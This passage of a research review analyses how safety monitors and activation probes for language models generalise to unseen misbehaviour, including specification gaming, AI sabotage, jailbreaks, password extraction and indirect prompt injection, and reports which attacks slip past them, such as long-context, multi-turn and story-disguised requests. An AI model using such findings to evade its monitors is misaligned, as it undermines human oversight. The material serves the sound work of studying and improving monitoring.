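Fine-tuning greatly improves detection of familiar kinds of misbehavior. Training a monitor on code violations cut its miss rate on that category from 59% to zero and also reduced false alarms. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and the version trained on everything missed 70%. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalizes poorly to unseen strategies. They found the same pattern with an eight-billion-parameter model.

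The increase in misses overstates the damage, though. False alarms on the same test set fell from 35% to 7%, so the fully trained monitor mostly became more reluctant to flag anything. A rough correction assumes that the monitor's underlying scores for gaming and for harmless code follow normal curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the gap between their means grows from about 0.4 standard deviations before fine-tuning to about 0.95 after it. Lowering the threshold until false alarms returned to 35% would reduce misses to about 29%, compared with 49% originally. The same calculation for the version trained only on code violations gives 46%, practically unchanged from the original.

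The evidence suggests that broad training transfers weakly to new kinds of misbehavior and narrow training almost not at all. Weak transfer is still a serious problem for a deployed monitor. Under the same assumption, the fully trained version would catch only about 8% of specification gaming in code at a 1% false alarm rate. The harmless samples here are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because each is a response to a request that also produced misbehavior.

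Training on sycophantic answers had the opposite effect on the threshold. The resulting version missed only 7% of specification gaming in code, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless code, so it barely distinguished the two.

We can't tell from these numbers whether fine-tuning removed any features, because a monitor that has lost a feature gives the same verdicts as one that still has it but doesn't use it.

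### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, measures how well probes for malicious prompts transfer between datasets. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful material, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads. The main probe is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations at the end of the user's message.

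An ordinary evaluation shuffles all the prompts and tests on a random portion, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. One very small dataset uses the same password prompt as another, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds.

The ordinary evaluation gave an AUROC of 99.6%, and leaving out whole datasets gave 91.2%, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was about as large for Gemma-3-27B, at 8.0 points, and much larger for two small Qwen models, at 15.4 and 16.5. For the six datasets with their own official test sets, Fomin also compared accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B:

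| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
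| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Some of these gaps come from the threshold. Fomin used a cutoff of 0.5 throughout, but the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. A better cutoff would not fix the gap on BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, because the probe ranked many of the attacks below harmless prompts (AUROC 65.5%). A developer also could not predict the failures from the type of attack. On InjecAgent, where the injection is in a tool's output, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

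Attacks in a held-out dataset may resemble those in the training datasets, so Fomin also left out whole categories, which is closer to what MOOD tests. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset missing to 44.6% with the category missing. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, it fell by a percentage point or less, to 69.8% and 61.6%. Other datasets of the same kind evidently helped little with those attacks, perhaps because their formats differ so much.

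The probes also catch far fewer attacks when false alarms must be rare. At a 3% false positive rate on harmless datasets, the Llama probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and 60.4% of indirect injections, about twice as many as Llama Guard caught at the same rate. At 0.4%, the probe caught about 20% of each.

### What the probes relied on

Fomin looked for shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, which makes it easier to interpret than a raw activation. Fomin trained a probe on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out and compared the weights. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

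$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out. A value near zero means its usefulness depends on a single dataset, and a negative value means its weight changes sign. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts. Eight fired about as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones and mostly identified a particular dataset. For example, every prompt from the Enron dataset is harmless, so email formatting that marks a prompt as coming from Enron can also predict the label. The other six fired more often on malicious prompts, but only because of which datasets were included. One of these kept 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. The share of features counted as shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56%, depending on where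 the cutoff is set between 0.3 and 0.7.

These shortcuts do not explain the 8.4-point gap, and Fomin does not claim they do. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some datasets changed far more than the average, with accuracy rising 21.4 points on one set of email injections and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that indicate an attack, so removing them does not solve the problem. Six other remedies, including reweighting and adversarial training, changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

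### Probes that transfer well, and some limits

The best counterexample comes from probes for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. On six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool-use conversations and red-teaming prompts, the probes had a mean AUROC of 91.6%. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to judge each conversation gave 92.9% but took far more compute.

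The probes were weaker in some respects than their average suggests. Two of the six datasets were not used to develop them. The probes beat every alternative except the prompted 70B model on one of these, a collection of red-teaming prompts, but did worse than nearly all the alternatives on the other, a mental health dataset. McKenzie and colleagues do not know why the probes did poorly there. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

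The shift is also easier than MOOD's in one respect. The text changes a great deal between training and testing, but the concept stays the same, because GPT-4o applied the same definition of "high-stakes" to both. The probes have to recognize a familiar property in unfamiliar writing, whereas a guard model trained without examples of lies about failed tool calls has to recognize a new kind of unsafe behavior. The probes can still make mistakes. One flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed.

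Adding 32 labeled examples from the target datasets clearly improved the probes. Only the probes' weights changed, so the activations must already have contained the useful information. Wu and Wei (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that probes also improve steadily with more labels, up to a million, and with larger underlying models. But their test examples resemble the training examples, so this does not establish that a million labeled examples of familiar behavior would help a probe detect an unfamiliar attack.

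A more flexible probe doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probes with polynomial ones, which also use products of activations, on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. On Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 97.8% on held-out training data to 88.0% on the separate test set. The polynomial probe's score fell from 98.3% to 88.9%. Across four models and five kinds of probe, the drop was between 9 and 13 points. A difference in labeling between the two sets could cause part of the drop, but the extra flexibility barely reduced it.

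Sabotage by AI models may be a more favorable case. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect it generalized well to settings extremely unlike their training data, though false positives could be a problem in deployment.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows more clearly why particular shifts break a probe. It describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All the training prompts were short, while some test prompts buried the request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of software code. The table gives percentages for three of the probes.

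| Test | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts: attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 |
| Long prompts: false alarms | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| New disguised attacks missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. A 500-token attack makes up less than 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the many other tokens can still outweigh the attack. The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, even though its training data included no long prompts.

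This repair worked because the information was present and the probe was diluting it. Taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to raise one. One variant caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

The other shifts were harder. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which the user's intent becomes clear only gradually, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable probe design and varied training data.

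### Changed features and ignored features

Probes and fine-tuned monitors can fail on the same input for different reasons. A linear probe computes a score $s = w^\top z + b$ from an activation vector $z$. Suppose a new attack shifts the vector by some amount $\delta$ that is perpendicular to $w$. Then

$$w^\top (z + \delta) + b = w^\top z + b$$

and the score does not move at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, $z$ has 4,096 dimensions and the score depends on only one direction among them. In the linear model that Yang, Kar and colleagues use to explain feature collapse, the penalty on large weights removes unused directions from $z$ itself. In a probe, the same kind of penalty removes them only from $w$.

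A distance detector added later will miss a new attack if fine-tuning has mapped that attack onto familiar conversations, as will any other detector that reads the resulting representation. The developer then has to change the training or read features from somewhere else. But if a probe has merely ignored $\delta$, a detector can still find it in the activations that the probe reads. Mahalanobis distance is well suited to this because it is most sensitive to low-variance directions, which the probe often had little reason to use. It also adds little computation, since the model has already computed the activations.

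In Fomin's experiments, probes lost much of their accuracy on new datasets even though the model's features had not changed. A similar failure in a fine-tuned monitor is therefore only weak evidence of feature collapse.

Fomin's results also suggest that the frozen activations retain plenty of information about whether a prompt is unfamiliar. A linear classifier was 89.1% accurate at identifying which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, compared with about 6% for guessing. But harmless datasets were distinguishable too, so a distance detector fitted without the Enron emails might well flag them just for being emails, much as MOOD's detector flagged harmless conversations in Swahili.

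Even intact features may not yield a useful distance, because ordinary variation across 4,096 dimensions can hide a small shift. In MOOD, pretrained activations added almost nothing to the guard model's average recall, which suggests that a similar problem can arise in practice.

Fomin tested one method based on Mahalanobis distance, and it did worse than the ordinary probe. Its average accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe, and on BIPIA its accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 63.1%. The method measures a prompt's distance to the average malicious prompt and to the average harmless prompt, then converts the two distances into class probabilities. Only the difference between the distances affects the verdict, so a prompt far from both averages can get the same score as one close to both. The result is therefore evidence against using distance to decide whether a prompt is malicious,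 but only weak evidence about whether distance can identify unfamiliar prompts.

Finally, a detector's performance depends on which vector it takes as input. If it is fitted to activations averaged over a whole prompt, its signal would be diluted in the same way as that of Gemini's linear probe, however well the model preserved the features of each token. Some probes also have hidden layers, trained on the same narrow labels as the output. A detector that uses activations from those layers can inherit feature collapse from the probe, even though the underlying language model has not changed.

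## Image classifiers trained on a single kind of image

Training a probe doesn't change the underlying features, so researchers have to study networks whose weights change to find out whether narrow training can destroy features. The most direct theory and measurements come from work on image classifiers trained on one kind of picture. In their 2025 paper on domain feature collapse, Yang and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, fine-tuned it to distinguish six types of colon tissue, and then gave it handwritten digits.

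The first OOD detection method scored images by softmax confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its top class. Although digits look nothing like tissue, a threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged 38.2% of ordinary tissue images. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but that is the average over eight sets of foreign images.) The false positive rate didn't follow visual similarity either. It was 3.3% for chest X-rays, which are at least medical images, and 96.1% for close-up photographs of textures.

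Even more strangely, a classifier of satellite images detected subtle novelty more easily than obvious novelty. Its false positive rate was 41.3% for satellite images of land types left out of its training and 49.8% for unrelated images such as digits and house numbers.

### A linear model that discards a direction

The linear model in Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper offers one explanation, and it is small enough to work through with numbers. Give each image two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is the label $y$, which is $+1$ for one tissue type and $-1$ for another. The second, $x_2$, has nothing to do with the label and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The network computes a one-number representation $z = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ and multiplies it by $w$ to get its output. Training chooses the three weights to minimize

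$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y w z}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(w^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2\right)$$

The first term is large when the output is wrong or hesitant, and the second penalizes large weights. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1.

Any nonzero $a_2$ adds random variation to the output, which raises the average of the first term because that term is convex. It also increases the weight penalty, so the best $a_2$ is exactly zero. The other two weights, $a_1$ and $w$, are equal at the optimum, where $e^{a_1 w} = 1/\lambda - 1 = 9$, so each is about 1.48.

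An ordinary image of the first tissue type, at $(1, 0.5)$, now has the representation 1.48. A foreign image at $(1, 100)$ is about a hundred standard deviations away from the training data, but its representation is also 1.48, so any score computed from $z$ is the same for both images.

In this model, the erasure is complete only if training reaches the optimum, where $a_2$ is zero and the foreign image can't be detected. If training stops when $a_2$ is still 0.001, the foreign image's representation is 1.58, while nearly all familiar images of the first type lie within 0.003 of 1.48. A distance score would then easily flag the foreign image, unless the familiar images varied a lot in some other feature.

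### What the information theorem proves

Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper makes a more general argument, using information theory. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information between two variables is the amount of uncertainty about one that knowing the other removes:

$$I(u;v) = H(u) - H(u \mid v)$$

A representation $z$ of an input $x$ is *sufficient* for a label $y$ if it keeps everything in $x$ that helps to predict $y$. It is also *minimal* if it can be computed from any other sufficient representation, which means that it contains nothing unnecessary. The information bottleneck theory treats training as a search for such a representation, by minimizing

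$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term charges for every bit that the representation keeps about the input, and the second rewards bits about the label.

The theorem splits the input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which determine the kind of image. It assumes that the two are independent. Suppose each is a fair coin toss. A representation $z$ that keeps only $x_y$ holds one bit and predicts the label perfectly. One that keeps both holds two bits and predicts no better, and one that keeps only $x_d$ gives no information about the label. The best representation therefore keeps only $x_y$, so $I(x_d;z) = 0$. The proof extends this comparison to any pair of independent features.

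In a single-domain training set, however, the domain never varies, since every image is colon tissue. If $x_d$ is constant, its entropy is zero and it has no mutual information with anything. A network could copy $x_d$ into its representation and still satisfy $I(x_d;z) = 0$ on the training data. The copy would add zero bits to the representation, so the network would also minimize the loss. Given a digit, it would produce a value of $x_d$ that never occurred in training, and a distance score would flag the digit. The proof excludes variables with zero entropy, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem about a constant domain.

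A more generous reading lets $x_d$ vary within the domain, as the shade of a stain varies between tissue images. The theorem then has real content, since a fully compressed representation ignores the shade. It still doesn't settle how the network responds to a value outside the familiar range. Suppose $x_d$ lies between 0 and 1 in training, and the network computes

$$z = x_y + \max(0,\; x_d - 10)$$

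This representation contains no information about $x_d$ on the training data, yet a foreign image with $x_d = 100$ changes it by 90. This possibility is not far-fetched, because networks like ResNet-50 are built from components of this form.

Inferring blindness on new inputs from zero information in training therefore requires a further argument. The weight penalty in the linear example provides one, because it shrinks an unused weight even if the corresponding feature never varies. The theorem contains nothing similar, and it describes only the idealized limit of full compression.

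Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) applied the same mathematics earlier to the opposite problem, detectors trained without labels, in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* These detectors learn from a substitute task, such as recognizing that two altered copies come from the same picture. They proved in their "label blindness" theorem that if the substitute task depends only on features independent of the labels, a minimal sufficient representation for that task contains no information about the labels. A detector built on that representation can't recognize a new class.

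Here the ignored feature does vary in training, so the theorem isn't empty in the way described above. Experiments testing it held out a quarter of the classes in three datasets and measured how well detectors recognized them as new. On facial expressions, softmax confidence from a network trained with labels reached an AUROC of 70.8%. Nearest-neighbor distance reached 52.0% on features from SimCLR, a method that uses the altered-copies task, and 46.1% on features from a network trained to predict how an image had been rotated. A network can learn to match two copies of a face without using its expression. On car models the figures were 69.2%, 52.5% and 51.1%, in the same order.

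Training on a substitute task instead of labels therefore changes which features are at risk of being lost, but doesn't prevent feature loss in general. The substitute task has to depend on the features that will distinguish the new failure.

### Neural collapse and the class subspace

Classifiers trained for long enough often approach a pattern called neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes four properties of this pattern. Each class's representations bunch tightly around their mean. The class means are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean. The classifier in effect assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's representation.

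With $C$ classes, the means differ along at most $C-1$ directions. Six types of colon tissue need only five of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's representation. In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues call the few directions with the most variance the class subspace. If $P$ projects a representation onto this subspace and $P_\perp$ onto everything outside it, the squared distance between two representations splits into two parts:

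$$\|z - z'\|^2 = \|P(z-z')\|^2 + \|P_\perp(z-z')\|^2$$

If the second part, which lies outside the class subspace, is tiny for both familiar and foreign images, straight-line distance depends almost entirely on position within the class subspace. A digit that lands near a tissue cluster there is hard to tell from tissue by this measure. Softmax confidence is affected more directly, because when the output weights line up with the class means, a shift outside the class subspace hardly changes the outputs.

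Yang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about nearest-neighbor scores. It assumes that foreign and familiar images differ by at most about $\varepsilon$ within the class subspace, and that the average squared length outside it is at most $\tau^2$. It then bounds the gap between the two sets of scores by roughly $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$. (The intermediate steps of the proof support only a term proportional to $\tau$, which is larger than $\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small.)

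A detector can still work when the gap is small, because it depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If nearest-neighbor distances are between 0.01 and 0.02 for familiar images and between 0.05 and 0.06 for foreign ones, the detector makes no mistakes even though the average gap is only 0.04. Neural collapse also shrinks the distances among familiar images, which could make a small gap easier to detect.

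On varied images, strong collapse often accompanies good detection. Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17 network on 100 ImageNet classes and found that its more collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images, with a correlation of 0.77. Later layers tend to be more collapsed, so depth could explain part of this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that in a strongly collapsed network with 200 classes, scores based on class means and near neighbors did best on larger shifts. They explain that the network's representations of familiar images point almost exactly along their class mean, while those of unfamiliar images fall between the means.

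In a small study, *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports an effect in the other direction. Adding a training penalty that pulled each class toward its center improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 94.8% to 93.7%.

These results can be consistent with the explanation for colon tissue. Neural collapse describes how a network represents its training images, while feature collapse concerns where it places new images among those representations. Telling 100 varied classes apart takes many features, and an unfamiliar image will probably differ in some of them, but telling six types of tissue apart may take very few. The tightness of the clusters may therefore matter less than the variety of features needed to separate them.

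### Rank measurements on eight datasets

Yang and colleagues measured how many directions the representations really use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\right)$$

When variance is spread equally over a number of directions, the effective rank is that number, whether 5 or 2,048. The table lists these measurements for fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers alongside detection results from the group's 2025 paper. Both papers used the same training settings, and the per-dataset scores that appear in both nearly match. The last two columns give the FPR@95 on foreign images.

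| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 53.0% | 12.5% |
| Fashion | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 63.7% | 52.1% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 76.6% | 3.8% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
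| Satellite images | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 49.8% | 13.7% |
| Garbage | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 42.0% | 13.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 71.8% | 44.2% |

In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes. The variance in these six is severely concentrated, with the top 64 directions holding at least 98% of it. Yoga is unusual because its effective rank is low but most of its variance lies within classes, so the few directions the network uses can't represent only the label.

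Classifiers trained on images of garbage or rocks collapse little. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images within each class, which the network can't discard without losing cues it needs. A photograph of marble might show a cliff, for example, and one shows a countertop.

The amount of training is another possible reason. The three datasets with the most within-class variance are also the three smallest. Every network trained for 300 passes through its data in batches of 256, so the colon tissue network received about 55,000 weight updates and the rock network about 1,500. With the published learning rate, momentum and weight penalty, a weight that the labels never influenced would shrink to about a millionth of its starting value in the colon network and to about 69% in the rock network. This rough calculation ignores the networks' normalization layers, but it means that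 the two exceptions don't clearly confirm the explanation based on variety. Training all eight networks for the same number of updates would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of training.

A low effective rank also doesn't show that features are gone. Suppose five directions share 99% of the variance equally, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 2,043. The effective rank is 5.6, although every direction still varies. Mahalanobis distance can use these low-variance directions if the estimated variances are accurate.

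The detection results count more strongly against the geometric account. If concentration caused the failures, rocks should be the easiest dataset, but it has the second-highest false positive rate with both scores. Kidney tissue is severely concentrated, yet it has the lowest rate with Mahalanobis distance. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out a causal link, but effective rank is a poor guide to which classifier will miss foreign images.

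Tracking a single network during training avoids some of those differences. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, which was pretrained on a very broad collection of unlabeled images. As fine-tuning went on, the network's effective rank fell and its FPR@95 on foreign images tended to rise. This supports the account better than the comparison across datasets, although both quantities could change during training without one causing the other.

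### The score matters as much as the features

Kidney tissue has the highest false positive rate with softmax confidence, at 76.6%, and the lowest with Mahalanobis distance, at 3.8%. Both scores come from the same trained network, so its representation contained the information that an image was foreign, but almost none of that information was reflected in softmax confidence.

The averages over ten datasets follow the same pattern but are less extreme. They exclude the rocks dataset, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier. The table gives the FPR@95 for two fine-tuned networks, first on foreign images and then on held-out classes (the same kind of image, but of types left out of training).

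| Score | ResNet-50, foreign | DINOv2, foreign | ResNet-50, held-out | DINOv2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47.7% | 36.4% | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| Energy | 41.4% | 37.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 38.9% | 43.0% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
| Neural collapse score | 36.1% | 35.3% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 25.8% | 25.4% | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% | 18.5% | 59.9% | 62.5% |

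The energy score combines all the class outputs into one number, and ReAct does much the same after capping unusually large activations. The neural collapse score measures how well a representation lines up with the output weights of its predicted class. These scores all depend on the directions that the classifier uses for its labels. The two distance scores can also use the rest of the representation, and they do much better on foreign images. Mahalanobis distance does best on them, as expected if training had shrunk the relevant features without erasing them.

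The choice of score still doesn't explain everything. For the colon classifier, Mahalanobis distance reduced the false positive rate from 96.1% to 13.2% on textures, but only from 38.2% to 27.7% on digits. With nearest-neighbor distance, DINOv2's average false positive rate was 0.9% before fine-tuning and 25.4% after, so fine-tuning made foreign images much harder to detect.

Starting from a pretrained network may also have preserved some features. The 2025 paper includes a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently. Its average rate with Mahalanobis distance was 34.7%, about twice that of the pretrained ResNet-50. The two networks differ in both starting point and training objective, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

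In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues measured the energy outside the class subspace, meaning the squared length of the part of the representation that lies there. They split each of the eight datasets five ways, holding out different classes each time. Foreign images had more of this energy than familiar ones in 38 of the 40 splits, including all ten for garbage and rocks.

Their distance theorem assumes that this energy is small for both kinds of image. The measurements don't contradict that assumption outright, because the larger amount can still be small in absolute terms. But a detector can use a small amount of energy if familiar images have less. The network may have compressed these directions and still left foreign images distinguishable from familiar ones.

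### How much of the information survives

Yang and colleagues measured detection, not mutual information, and their 2025 paper connects the two with Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a variable from a given amount of information about it. For an equal mixture of familiar and foreign images, "familiar or foreign?" is a one-bit question. If a detector answers it with error rate $e$, the representation must contain at least

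$$I \;\ge\; 1 - H_b(e), \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about the answer. Good detection therefore proves that information is present. Poor detection proves very little, because the detector may have ignored the information.

On average for their ResNet-50, softmax confidence at its FPR@95 threshold misses 5% of foreign images and wrongly flags 38.9% of familiar ones, an error rate of about 22% on an equal mixture of the two. The inequality guarantees at least 0.24 bits at that error rate. Mahalanobis distance has an error rate of about 10.6% on the same mixture, which guarantees at least 0.51 bits. Both scores come from the same network, so the higher bound applies to it. For kidney tissue, that bound is 0.74 bits.

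On average, fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers keep at least half of the one bit needed to separate familiar images from these foreign ones. The true amount could be much higher, and a classifier trained with labels to separate the two sets of representations would give a tighter estimate. This result contradicts the conclusion that narrow training leaves a network unable to tell foreign images from familiar ones. It is consistent with the theorem, which only concerns information on the training data, where every image is familiar.

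Testing only whether a classifier can detect foreign images is also undemanding, because digits and textures differ from tissue in many ways, and the classifier can pass if its features preserve any of these differences. A feature that matters for only one unusual kind of input could be missing entirely without affecting these averages.

That limits how far the results carry over to monitors of language models. In the MOOD benchmark, harmless chats in Swahili resemble foreign images, and the guard model's activations set them apart. The withheld misbehavior is closer to a held-out class, because it appears in ordinary English conversations with an assistant. On held-out classes, every score in the table wrongly flags at least 59.9% of familiar images. Classifiers can therefore keep plenty of information about foreign images and still be bad at spotting new classes.

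A weight penalty would also have a different effect in MOOD's guard models, which use LoRA. In the linear example, the penalty pulls unused weights toward zero. In LoRA, a penalty on the added matrices pulls the model back toward its pretrained state, so it would tend to preserve unused features. Fine-tuning could still suppress a feature that interferes with predicting the labels, but the weight penalty wouldn't be the cause.

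## Text classifiers before and after fine-tuning

Text classifiers allow a more direct test of what fine-tuning does, because researchers have run the same distance detector on a language model before and after fine-tuning. The published results seem to conflict. Fine-tuning makes the detector much better in some studies and nearly useless in others.

The earlier studies mostly used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters. They count familiar text as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar texts that go undetected when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar texts. This share is called the miss rate below, and random guessing would give a miss rate of 95%.

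### Three studies of RoBERTa

In 2021 Podolskiy and colleagues obtained the best results then reported for out-of-domain intent detection, the task of spotting requests that a dialog system wasn't trained to recognize. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify requests by intent (what the user wants), then gave it requests that matched none of its classes. Mahalanobis distance missed 7.3% of these on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, and 1.0% on ROSTD, which has 12. Softmax confidence missed 12.5% and 1.8%. Before fine-tuning, familiar and unfamiliar requests looked much the same along every principal direction, but afterwards the unfamiliar ones deviated clearly along the minor directions. The remaining errors were often close calls. For example, a system trained on requests to send a text message accepted "read my friend's text message".

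Two years later, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, came close to the opposite conclusion. Their familiar data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions on 20 topics, and their unfamiliar data came from seven other datasets. With Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa without any fine-tuning missed 0.0% of the texts from six datasets and 1.2% from the seventh. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 topics, it missed 8.7% to 28.5%, depending on the dataset.

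Uppaal and colleagues also tried two other training objectives: continued pretraining on the familiar text before fine-tuning, and supervised contrastive learning. Neither prevented the decline, which grew as training went on. With the extra pretraining, AUROC on one of the seven datasets fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. They therefore suggest stopping early. Freezing RoBERTa and training only an output layer would avoid the problem, but reached only 61% accuracy on the 20 topics, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

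Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found both effects in one set of experiments. Four of their tests used text with the same labels but a new source and style, and the other four used text from the same source but in classes left out of training. The table gives their miss rates for Mahalanobis distance.

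| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Labels in training | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews (SST-2) | Long movie reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | Short movie reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 2 | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 2 | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| News Category | New topics | 5 | 90.1% | 58.2% |
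| AGNews | New topics | 4 | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD requests | New requests | 12 | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 requests | New requests | 150 | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four tests of a new style and better in all four tests of new classes. The first and last rows show the contrast most clearly. Before fine-tuning on short movie reviews, a classifier caught essentially every long review. Afterward it missed 91.3% of them, hardly better than guessing. On CLINC150, fine-tuning cut the miss rate from 73.3% to 12.3%.

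So the earlier papers conflict much less than they seem to, because Podolskiy and colleagues tested new intents, while Uppaal and colleagues mostly tested new domains. When Uppaal and colleagues split a news dataset by topic, so that familiar and unfamiliar articles came from the same source, their results also reversed. The pretrained model missed 93.9% of the articles on new topics, and the fine-tuned model missed 46.7%.

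### Why the kind of novelty matters

Measurements by Uppaal and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. In the pretrained model, the average representations of the different news topics differed in direction by only about 3 degrees, while individual articles were typically 9 degrees from their topic's average. The topics overlapped, so an article on a new topic landed among articles on familiar topics. A text from another domain fell outside the cluster and was easy to detect. After one pass of fine-tuning, the topics were about 89 degrees apart. Articles on new topics and texts from another domain now both tended to fall between the clusters, closer to the familiar data than texts from the other domain had been before fine-tuning.

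The choice of distance also matters here. On the pretrained model's representations of the news articles, Mahalanobis distance detected new topics with an AUROC of 55.0%, compared with 81.6% for nearest-neighbor distance. The pretrained features therefore carried information about new topics, but Mahalanobis distance captured little of it.

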